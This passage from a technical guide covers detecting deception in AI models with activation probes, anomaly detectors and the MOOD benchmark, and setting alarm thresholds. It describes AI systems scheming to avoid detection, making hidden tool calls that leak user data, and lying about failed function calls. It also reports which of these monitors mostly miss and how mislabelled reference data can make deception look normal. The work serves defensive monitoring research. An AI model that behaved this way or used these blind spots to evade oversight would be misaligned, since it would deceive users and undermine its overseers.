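The to-do list assistant's false confirmation may well get a low probe score and a high anomaly score. An honest report of the same failure might too, so the developer would need the log to tell them apart.

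The meaning of a low anomaly score depends on the examples used to fit the detector. *AdaptiveGuard* pairs a small guard model with a detector that scores each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt or the average unsafe prompt, whichever is closer. A prompt close to known unsafe prompts therefore gets a low anomaly score, and the guard has to catch it. A high score means the prompt is unlike anything in the guard's training data. A detector fitted only to honest examples may also give familiar deception a high score, so it is more likely to flag the same cases as the probe.

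### Flagging on either score

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if either score is high. The combined false-positive rate is then the sum of the two separate rates, minus the share of harmless cases that both detectors flag. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the general limits for *n* chances of a false alarm at a rate of *p* each. The total rate lies between *p* and *np*, and it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the chances are independent. Two detectors with false-positive rates of 0.5% each therefore together flag between 0.5% and 1% of harmless cases.

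An invented example shows what this rule can gain and lose. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe alone catches 60% of familiar deception (the kinds in its training data) and 5% of novel deception (all other kinds). At a 0.5% rate, the probe catches 50% of familiar and 3% of novel deception, and an anomaly detector catches 20% of each.

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the anomaly detector catches 20% of whatever the probe misses:

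familiar: 50% + 20% × 50% = 60%

novel: 3% + 20% × 97% = 22.4%

| Monitor, within a 1% false-positive budget | Familiar deception caught | Novel deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 60% | 5% |
| Either score, independent errors | 60% | 22.4% |
| Either score, with all the anomaly detector's familiar catches among the probe's | 50% | 22.4% |

If the probe and the anomaly detector make independent errors, the pair catches over four times as much novel deception as the probe alone and no less familiar deception. But if the probe already catches every familiar case that the anomaly detector catches, recall on familiar deception falls to 50%, because the stricter probe threshold lowers recall by 10 points and the anomaly detector recovers none of the missed cases. The pair then catches less deception overall than the probe alone, unless novel cases make up more than about 36% of the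 total.

By contrast, overlap between false alarms is useful. If both detectors flag the same odd but harmless conversations, the combined false-positive rate stays below 1% and the developer can loosen both thresholds.

Two detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors, as the shared failures on the quirky models suggest. Keenan and colleagues argue for pairing activation-based methods with functional attribution, because an attacker who disguises the activations could defeat every method that relies on them.

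As developers add detectors, each one also gets a smaller share of the false-alarm budget. Natarajan and colleagues recommend probes matched to the particular kinds of deception an organisation expects. Ten such probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to 10% of harmless cases. Long tasks have a similar effect. If a probe and an anomaly detector both run at every step of a ten-step task, they have 20 chances to raise a false alarm. At 0.5% per chance, they would flag about 9.5% of harmless tasks if the alarms were independent.

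### Adding the scores

A developer can instead put the two scores on a common scale, add them, and set one threshold for the total. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores were much smaller, so a plain sum would have depended almost entirely on the distance. Developers can standardise both scores on harmless cases, as they do with scores from different layers.

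Suppose the rescaled scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution on harmless cases. For a total false positive rate of about 1%, the either-score rule flags a case when at least one score reaches 2.58 (0.5% for each score), and the sum rule flags it when the two scores add up to 3.29. Only the sum rule catches a case that scores 1.8 on both detectors, since the total is 3.6. Only the either-score rule catches a case that scores 0 on the probe and 3 on the anomaly detector. The sum rule is therefore better for deception that raises both scores a little, while the either-score rule is better for deception that leaves the probe's score unchanged.

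Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each score. If they fit the weights to known examples of deception, the probe will probably dominate, because it learned from similar examples. Feng and colleagues use a rule that avoids this:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. This gives the anomaly score as much influence as possible without the loss of familiar recall in the invented example, and it needs no examples of novel failures. AUROC would be a poor guide for choosing λ because it can fall while performance at a fixed false-alarm limit improves, as happened at a 10% limit in an exploratory case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

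### Running a cheap detector first

The third option is to run detectors that need little compute on every conversation, and a more compute-intensive one only on the conversations they flag. This could make functional attribution practical. If the first stage flags 5% of 10,000 conversations, the chip time for attribution on the Llama model falls from about 72 hours to 3.6.

The order matters because the second stage can't recover anything the first stage misses. If developers used the anomaly detector only to check the probe's alarms, a case would be flagged only if it scored high on both. In the invented example, with independent errors, that would catch 3% × 20% = 0.6% of novel deception, less than the probe would catch alone. A probe and a Mahalanobis distance both take little extra compute once the model has produced its activations, so developers can run both in the first stage with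 loose thresholds and pass on anything that either one flags.

A more expensive second stage isn't necessarily more accurate. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which a linear probe with 5,377 parameters identified harmful prompts better than much larger language models prompted to act as monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception probes outperformed text monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. The second stage is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as a tool's log, the effect of changing the weights, or a person's knowledge of the task.

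### The MOOD benchmark

The fullest test of combining anomaly scores with targeted detectors is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out certain known failures, then tested the monitors on those failures.

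The guard models were trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The user messages came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. A language model wrote replies with varying levels of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each reply was. A separate set of 533,620 general examples was used to train models to follow instructions. A language model also searched the training data for the excluded types of failure. It reported most types in at most a few per cent of conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these reports to the model's mistakes.

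The benchmark tests seven types of failure:

- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example by encoding it.
- **Function-call lies:** the assistant pretends that a missing function exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant makes a harmful call without telling the user. In one example, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation log before answering.
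- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant writes out a hidden harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection, then gives a friendly reply.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling replies:** the assistant gives subtly harmful advice that would make the user easier to exploit.

Feng and colleagues tried four ways of detecting unfamiliar conversations. The first takes the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that their scores will differ on unusual conversations. The second measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The third measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's final-layer activations and those for safe conversations. The fourth prompts an instruction-following model to rate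 its certainty about whether the conversation is acceptable.

### Results by type of failure

The table gives the share of failures caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. For each monitor, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure type | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Guard + certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
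| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Function-call lies | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
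| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 41.2% |

According to the study's abstract, adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raises recall from 39% to 45%. The text gives a gain of 4 to 7 points from adding one or both. This range matches the published averages, in which perplexity adds 4.3 points, Mahalanobis distance 6.0 and the two together 6.9. The abstract's 45% does not quite match the average recall of 45.7% with both, which would round to 46%. It may come from an appendix that gives 44.8% for the same combination at the same false-positive rate.

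The published averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every monitor detects well. On the seven unforeseen types alone, using both detectors raises recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is a little larger than in the published averages, but the combined monitor still misses about three in five unforeseen failures.

The improvement is also uneven. Adding both detectors raises recall by 24 points on jailbreaks and 14 on scheming, but the best monitor in the table still catches fewer than 3% of function-call lies, 10% of hidden tool calls and 2% of insecure code. The instruction-following model, used alone to rate how acceptable a conversation was, catches 14.7% of hidden tool calls but does much worse than the guard model overall. Function-call lies and hidden tool calls are the types in which the assistant most plainly misleads the user about its own actions, so the overall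 gain is a poor guide to how well such a pair would detect deception.

The scheming result is more encouraging, but any monitor could read the harmful plan in the assistant's written reasoning. The unfamiliar format of that reasoning may itself raise the anomaly score. The benchmark's only unusual but harmless conversations are the Swahili ones, so it doesn't test whether harmless written reasoning would also be flagged.

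Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity helps with sycophancy because flattery makes many words in a reply hard to predict. It can miss a function-call lie, which may contain only a few unusual words, because averaging over the whole conversation hides them. For the Mahalanobis detector, they plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and so did sycophantic and controlling replies. Function-call failures and insecure code lay further away, and the detector increased recall on these by the largest proportion. However, recall started so low that a sixfold increase for function-call lies raised it only from 0.6% to 3.6%.

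Using both anomaly scores can be worse than using only the better one. The guard model catches 8.5% of hidden tool calls with Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% with perplexity, but 2.2% with both. The researchers averaged the two scores, so the uninformative perplexity score weakened the useful signal from Mahalanobis distance.

The gains also depend on the false-alarm limit. According to the appendix, Mahalanobis distance raised the published average from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false-positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%, where the best combination reached 36.0%. Anomaly detection added less at the stricter limit, which is the kind a busy service would need.

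### Larger guards and broader training

Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard model combined with anomaly detection can outperform a guard model 20 times larger. With both detectors, the monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The perplexity detector needs a second small model, but together the two small models have about a tenth as many parameters as the large guard.

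The small combination's lead over the large guard comes from scheming, where it caught 43.3% and the large guard caught 24.8%. The small guard had already caught 35.8% of scheming without an anomaly detector, so a large part of the lead doesn't come from anomaly detection. On the other six unforeseen types, the large guard averaged 29.1% and the small combination 27.6%. The result also doesn't extend to Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter combination reached 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard 40.4%. A developer could reasonably conclude that anomaly detection takes little compute to add, but not that it reliably replaces a larger guard.

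Training a guard model on more types of failure improved recall on unseen types more than adding anomaly detectors did. For each type of failure, the researchers trained a guard on the original data plus the other six types. With Gemma 2 9B, these guards averaged 51.8% recall on the types left out of their training, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both anomaly detectors. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls. In all six models tested, the broadly trained guards had a higher average than any combination of the original guard with an anomaly detector.

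This comparison somewhat favours broader training because some of the types resemble each other. Training on one kind of function-call failure helps with the other, but an unforeseen failure may not resemble anything in the training data. Insecure code, which is unlike the other types, still reached only 1.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse data does not reliably solve the problem. But they don't report what an anomaly detector adds to a broadly trained guard, which a developer with good safety data would need to know.

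### From guard models to deception probes

A deception probe uses the activations of the model that is speaking, so it may miss different cases than a guard model does. The number of extra failures an anomaly detector catches when added to a guard model therefore doesn't indicate how many it would catch when added to a probe.

The Mahalanobis distances in MOOD also come from the guard model's activations, which affects the result considerably. When Feng and colleagues used last-token activations from the original Gemma model, before they had trained it to judge safety, the published average was 39.4%, only 0.6 points above the guard alone. That training seems to have made unusual failures stand out in the activations. A deceiving model's own activations would not have that advantage, although they might contain information that does not appear in the transcript.

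No published study appears to have tested a deception probe and an anomaly detector together on the monitored model's activations. The closest work compares targeted and anomaly detectors on other kinds of misbehaviour without combining them. Chen and colleagues ran both on the same activations to detect harmful content. At a 5% false-positive rate, a linear probe trained on labelled examples caught 90.5% to 96.4% of the harmful content in the five larger models, while the best anomaly detector for each model caught 45.7% to 72.5%. They didn't report how many of the anomaly detector's catches the probe had missed, so their results don't show how much the two would have caught together.

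*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* compares an anomaly score with a supervised detector on jailbreaks. The anomaly score came closest to matching the supervised detector when an elaborate template surrounded the harmful request, and fell furthest behind when the request was harmful but ordinary in form. A false confirmation is also ordinary in form, so an anomaly detector may add little to detecting one.

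*AdaptiveGuard* combines the two kinds of detector. Its anomaly detector caught 95.5% of jailbreak prompts that were new to the guard model, and the system then used those prompts to update the guard. However, the researchers had used other jailbreaks in training to help the guard separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. Many of the prompts also looked strange because attackers had encoded them or hidden them in computer code.

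Researchers could use the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues released to test whether adding an anomaly detector helps a probe catch novel deception. They could leave out several of its 28 sources to serve as the novel deception, train the probe on the rest, and fit the detector to the same model's activations on honest transcripts. They could then compare the pair with the probe alone at the same total false-positive rate. They would also need unfamiliar honest transcripts, because otherwise a detector that flagged everything new would look successful.

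## Setting the threshold and reducing false alarms

Developers have to choose a threshold, the score above which a case counts as an alarm. Deception may be so rare that almost every alarm is false even at a strict threshold. A threshold slightly too low can add thousands of harmless cases to the review queue, while one slightly too high can miss most of the deception that the detector would otherwise have caught.

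### Choosing a threshold from held-out cases

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect conversations that people have checked and found harmless, and split them into two sets. Fit the detector to one set and hold out the other.
2. Score each held-out case exactly as the monitor will score new ones.
3. For a 1% false-positive rate, take the 99th percentile of those scores as the threshold, so that 1% of held-out cases lie above it.
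4. Score a sample of harmless conversations from recent traffic and check that the detector flags about 1% of them. Repeat this regularly and after every change to the model.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives a more exact version of the third step. For each new case, developers compute

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (number of held-out cases + 1)

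and raise an alarm if *p* is 0.01 or less. With 200 held-out cases, the new case must score higher than all of them, or all but one. On average this rule flags at most 1% of harmless cases, whichever detector produced the scores. The guarantee requires that new harmless cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and that developers did not fit the detector to the held-out cases.

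A threshold can be useless if developers set it on the same examples they used to fit the detector. Suppose they fit a mean and covariance matrix to 10,000 normally distributed vectors with 4,096 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those vectors average about 4,096, but those of new vectors from the same source average about 6,940, because the fitted matrix reflects chance patterns in the 10,000 examples. A threshold based on the smaller distances would flag nearly every harmless conversation.

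Errors in the second step can be harder to notice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported very high recall for their deception probe at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set the threshold on token scores pooled from all the harmless replies, instead of one score per reply. When pooled, a 500-token reply counts a hundred times as much as a 5-token one, so short harmless replies with high scores hardly affect the threshold. After the correction, recall fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

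For an agent, the unit to score is usually the whole task, since that is what someone has to review. If any step can trigger the alarm, the task's score is the highest score among its steps. A threshold set on single steps would flag too many harmless tasks, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

The held-out cases should also resemble real use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its threshold on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, only 46% of them in English, after removing duplicates, messages flagged as toxic, and anything that matched the probes' training data. It also removed messages over 512 tokens, so its threshold is a poor guide to false alarms on long ones. When it instead set the 1% threshold on another collection of real chats, a linear probe missed 326 of 344 requests that it should have caught, up from 270.

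### How uncertain the 99th percentile is

Even with ideal data, the threshold depends on a small number of high scores. With 200 held-out cases, it is the second-highest score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result to show how much the true false-positive rate can vary. For *n* held-out cases and a target rate α, the true rate follows the distribution

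Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = (*n* + 1)α, rounded down

A Beta distribution describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. For a 1% target, it gives these ranges:

| Held-out cases | Threshold | True false-positive rate, 95% range | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.12–2.75% | 1,200–27,500 |
| 2,160 | 21st-highest score | 0.60–1.42% | 6,000–14,200 |
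| 20,000 | 200th-highest score | 0.87–1.14% | 8,700–11,400 |

The middle row uses 20,000 cases, the number of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues used to set thresholds for MOOD, their benchmark of unforeseen failures. The sampling error in that row is small enough for most planning. But if developers used the same cases to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold would again depend on the second-highest score, and the relative uncertainty would be as large as in the first row.

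Developers who must not exceed a limit can choose a stricter threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, which is possible only if

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% limit on the false alarm rate and 299 for a 1% limit. With only 299 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. The true false alarm rate then averages about 0.33%, so the detector has lower recall than a 1% limit would have allowed. With 20,000 cases, the threshold can be roughly the 177th-highest score, and the average rate rises to about 0.88%. One of the study's tests had only 23 suitable cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms at all. The study therefore does not count the lack of false alarms in that test as a success.

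### Rechecking on real traffic

A larger held-out set does not help if its conversations are unlike those the detector will see in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors on four chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and malicious examples at each layer and looks for departures from the harmless pattern, so it is partly an anomaly detector. Depending on the model, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

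With so few held-out prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. However, MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when they set it on Dolly. The difference therefore came mainly from the kind of prompt rather than the number.

With a threshold set on a larger sample of ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, so much of its apparent success had depended on the extra false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, it caught 11.4% of the jailbreaks that add an optimised suffix to the request, and at 7.6% it caught all of them. The AgentDecept probe's recall also changed sharply between the 1% and 2% false-positive limits. So a small error in the threshold can change recall far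 more than it changes the false-positive rate.

### Base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 10 are deceptive. The monitor has a false-positive rate of exactly 1% and a recall of 45%, close to the published average for the best combination in MOOD. Then

false alarms = 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000

true alarms = 10 × 45% = 4.5

Only about one alarm in 2,200 is true. If a person needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours.

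A second check can reduce the queue considerably. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alarms and passes only 1% of the false ones:

false alarms left = 10,000 × 1% = 100

true alarms left = 4.5 × 80% = 3.6

About one alarm in 29 is now true, and the review takes less than nine hours. However, the two stages together miss 6.4 of the 10 deceptive conversations, compared with 5.5 for the first stage alone.

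This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second is as accurate on flagged conversations as on any others. This assumption is unlikely to hold if both checks respond to the same unusual features. If the second check also flagged 10% of the false alarms, rather than 1%, then 1,000 would remain. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as a tool's log.

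A recall of 45% is also optimistic for deception. Among the MOOD monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, the one that did best on function-call lies caught 2.7% of them. If all 10 deceptive conversations per million were of that kind, this monitor would produce one true alarm for about every 3.7 million conversations, and no second check could recover the lies it missed.

### Causes of harmless alarms

If the alarm rate rises, developers can often find the cause from what the flagged cases have in common:

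| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| New language or topic | Alarms cluster in one language, subject or customer, and their activations move away from the trusted set in the same direction |
| Long text | The alarm rate rises with length, even among routine conversations |
| Odd formatting | Alarms share a template, pasted table or damaged characters, and the score falls when someone reformats the same content |
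| Changed label balance | Alarms follow one answer or outcome, whether or not the model reported it correctly |
| Model update | Scores for the same stored conversations change as soon as the new version goes into use |
| Maximum over many tokens and layers | A single token or layer triggers each alarm, usually a different one each time, while the average score stays normal |

Several of these are forms of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct judgement of each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists hardware and software faults among the causes of covariate shift, along with changes in the environment and biased sampling. A sudden rise in alarms may therefore come from the software around the model. For example, if a fault removes the system prompt from every conversation,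 all the activations may look unusual even though users are behaving as before.

Changes in label balance are easy to mistake for deception. If an outage makes 30% of the to-do list assistant's function calls fail instead of the usual 1%, the detector may flag many honest reports of failure. The quirky datasets had a similar problem, since nearly all the trusted answers on some subjects were "true". Developers can check for this problem by comparing alarm rates for reports of successful and failed calls, using only reports that the log confirms.

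The best evidence on model updates comes from targeted probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety tasks on two open models, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the variant. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but had moved to a different direction.

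Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, and this repaired all 111 affected cases selected for repair. Anomaly detectors may be more sensitive to updates than probes are, since a shift in any direction can raise their scores. But realignment is riskier for them, because if an update makes a model deceptive in most conversations, mapping its new activations onto the old distribution could remove the change that the detector should find. It is safer to record the trusted conversations again with the updated model, after checking its answers.

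### The Swahili test

For the Swahili test mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues used 500 translated harmless conversations. With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the guard model alone flagged none of the translated ones. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The combined monitor's false-positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while its average recall on the benchmark stayed at 44.8%. If 1% of a service's million conversations were in Swahili, false alarms in that language would fall from 9,840 to 760, still far more than the 100 that a 1% false-positive rate would give.

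So few examples can have such a large effect because the covariance matrix gives extra weight to large deviations. Suppose *n* trusted vectors have a variance of σ² in some direction, and developers add *k* vectors that all lie a distance δ from the old mean in that direction. If *s* = *k* / (*n* + *k*) is the added share, the squared Mahalanobis distance of another such case becomes approximately

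(1 − *s*)² δ² / (σ² + *s*(1 − *s*) δ²)

After *k* examples are added to *n* trusted vectors, the squared distance is at most *n*/*k*, however large the shift δ is. With 1,000 trusted vectors, a variance of 1 and a shift of 40, adding 20 examples reduces the squared distance from 1,600 to about 48.

The Swahili result probably overstates how easily developers can fix false alarms in general. The conversations were all translations of one kind of chat, whereas real Swahili speakers would also raise new subjects and write in different ways. Recall stayed the same on average across the benchmark's existing failure types, but the researchers did not test whether the adjusted detector would catch deception in Swahili.

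### When a deceptive case becomes normal

The same arithmetic applies if a reviewer adds a deceptive conversation to the trusted set by mistake. In the example with 1,000 trusted vectors, one such mistake would cut the squared distance of similar conversations from 1,600 to about 615, and 20 would cut it to 48. With a nearest-neighbour score, a single mistake could make similar deception look normal.

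The risk depends on where the added cases come from. If developers took 20 alarms at random from the 10,000 in the earlier example and added them unchecked, the chance of including a deceptive one would be about 0.9%. If they took 20 of the roughly 104 alarms that survived the second check, it would be about 50%. The second source is much riskier, but it is also more tempting to use because the queue is shorter.

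Reviewers can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the assistant's statements were true, as well as an explanation for the high score. "It was in Swahili" explains the score but doesn't show that the assistant was honest. For function calls, reviewers should compare the assistant's statements with the log. At least one reviewer should be able to read the conversation in its original language, and a second should judge each case without seeing the first verdict. If the reviewers can't establish whether a case is harmless, they should leave it out.

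Developers can also collect and verify ordinary conversations in the new language, and add those to the detector's reference data instead of alarms. After each addition, they should refit the detector, reset the threshold and test the detector again on planted deceptions, including some in the new language. If recall falls, they can undo the change, provided they recorded which cases they added and when.

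The test should cover many kinds of deception, because changing the reference data can weaken detection of some of them. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 600 malicious reference prompts from one dataset with prompts resembling the suffix jailbreaks. Detection of those jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3. But on Mistral, average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, while replacing the 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones lowered it only to 41.7%. This is only indirect evidence about adding harmless examples, because the change involved malicious ones. Still, a developer who had tested only the targeted jailbreak on Llama-3 would have missed the drop on Mistral.

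### Fixed, per-domain and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to test and explain. When the number of alarms rises, developers know that the scores have changed and can look for the reason. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as traffic changes, and a single overall false-alarm rate can hide higher rates for some kinds of traffic. On one agent benchmark in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall and 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack cases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

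Developers can set a separate threshold for each domain, such as a language, product or kind of task, at that domain's 99th percentile. This can give users in different domains similar false-positive rates, but each domain then needs its own held-out cases. With twenty domains of 1,000 cases each, every threshold is as uncertain as one set from 1,000 cases, even though there are 20,000 cases in total. A high threshold in a domain with varied harmless traffic can also let deception through. A model or user that can choose the domain, for instance by switching languages, can move to the one with the most lenient threshold.

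A compromise is to compute a threshold for each domain and use the highest one everywhere. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used this approach for a different problem, detecting a hidden watermark in generated text. On one model, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms flagged 4.1% to 4.7% of texts from other sources. Using the strictest of four thresholds kept the false alarm rate near 1% for every source but modestly reduced detection. The reduction could be much larger for anomaly detection, since one very unusual domain would raise the threshold for all the others.

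An adaptive threshold is based on recent traffic, for example by flagging the highest-scoring 1% of the past week's conversations. This keeps the workload constant, but the threshold also rises when high-scoring deception becomes more common. Suppose an update makes 20,000 of a million weekly conversations deceptive, and all of them score above every harmless one. The adaptive threshold flags 10,000 conversations and misses half the deception. A fixed threshold, set to flag 1% of conversations before the update, would flag all 20,000 plus about 9,800 harmless ones. The number of alarms would roughly triple, which would itself be a warning.

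Frequently resetting the threshold also weakens the statistical guarantee. If developers set a new threshold every month with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, and the months are independent, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds fails to meet the limit could be as high as 46%.

Most services can reasonably keep the threshold fixed between scheduled reviews and reset it using only recent conversations that people have checked. Developers can add separate thresholds for domains with enough verified cases. They should also track the overall alarm rate and the scores of a fixed set of planted deceptions, so that they notice if the threshold gradually loosens.

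### The harmless reference data a probe needs

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an essay on the limits of methods such as deception probes, points out that probes, like anomaly detectors, need harmless examples. A high probe score suggests deception only if honest models rarely score that high, so developers need to know how honest models' scores are distributed.

That distribution is hard to obtain for test models with planted behaviour. Researchers may create one model by light fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, and either kind of training could change the probe's scores without making the model deceptive. The models' replies may also differ in length, style or language. A deceptive model may therefore score higher than an honest one because of how researchers trained it or how it writes.

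Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of their eight models with secret goals. They based it on the model's honest denials of goals it did not have, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 2%. The actual rates were 0.7% to 1.8%, and the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the false denials. Comparing each model with itself removes many differences in training and style. However, the researchers knew which denials were honest because they had planted the goals. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to establish this another way, and mistaking lies for honest denials would put them into the reference distribution.

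The objection weakens one argument for using a probe alone, since developers need verified harmless conversations with either method. But an anomaly detector still needs more of them. After training a probe, developers only have to estimate the distribution of a single score, and a few thousand harmless cases may be enough for that. With an anomaly detector, they also have to estimate how normal activations vary across thousands of dimensions before they can set the threshold.

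## Investigating a flagged case

A high anomaly score shows that a conversation differs from the trusted ones, but not how or why. Developers can investigate in six steps, starting with those that take the least work:

1. Find the tokens and layers that raised the score.
2. Compare the case with the nearest trusted examples.
3. Split the distance by direction.
4. Read the features or concepts active there.
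5. Run targeted probes.
6. Change the suspected activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but no published study appears to have applied all six to a case flagged by an activation anomaly detector.

Suppose a detector flags the to-do list assistant's message that it has added "buy groceries". Developers should check the log first. If the function succeeded, the message was true, and something new but harmless probably triggered the alarm. In this case the log shows an error, so the message was false. As discussed earlier, the assistant may have overlooked the error, confirmed the request out of habit, or concealed the failure, and only the last would be deception.

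| Step | Points to harmless novelty | Points to error | Points to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and layers | The score is high at unfamiliar text and normal at the assistant's claim | The score is high at the error message and normal at the confirmation | The score at the confirmation is higher than for true confirmations or honest admissions of failure |
| Nearest trusted examples | Accurate reports in a similar language, topic or format | True confirmations of successful calls | Honest admissions of failure, or no close match |
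| Directions | A known harmless difference explains the distance | The failed call explains the distance | A large distance remains after allowing for the failed call |
| Concepts | The new language, topic or format | Success, with failure only near the error message | Failure and concealment together, at several tokens of the reply |
| Probes | Scores match those of honest replies in the same setting | A probe for failed calls scores low at the confirmation | Probes for failed calls and for deception both score high there |
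| Changed activations | Removing the unfamiliar element lowers the score and leaves the report accurate | Strengthening the failure signal makes the assistant admit the failure | Suppressing the concealment signal makes the assistant admit the failure |

### Locating and splitting the distance

Developers locate the anomaly by scoring each token and layer separately against trusted tokens of the same kind. In this example, the score peaks at the error message and stays moderately high through the confirmation. The peak is expected because failed calls are rare in the trusted set. Attention carries information about the error to later tokens, so the score might also be raised if the model honestly admitted the error.

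Developers therefore need to compare the flagged confirmation with both true confirmations and honest admissions. If the trusted set contains too few failures, they can rerun the conversation several times and keep the replies where the assistant admits the problem. They can also vary the task, the function and the error message to see which change affects the score. If the nearest trusted examples are honest admissions, the assistant was probably still representing the failure when it wrote the confirmation, so it is less likely to have overlooked the error.

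The next step is to measure how much of the distance comes from the failed call itself. After whitening, which gives the trusted data equal variance in every direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over perpendicular directions:

*d*² = (*v*₁ · *h*)² + (*v*₂ · *h*)² + …

Here *h* is the whitened vector and each *v* is a direction of length 1. Developers can choose *v*₁ to point from the average true confirmation to the average honest admission. Suppose there are 4,096 dimensions and the case has a squared distance of 5,200, about 12 standard deviations above the harmless average of 4,096. If *v*₁ accounts for 900 of this, the remaining 4,300 is only about 2 standard deviations above average. Most of the excess distance then came from the failed call and would have been there even if the assistant had been honest.

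The remainder could still contain a small signal of deception. If the data follow a normal distribution, the largest contribution among 4,095 directions in a harmless case will typically be about 14 by chance, so a contribution of 60 would be worth investigating.

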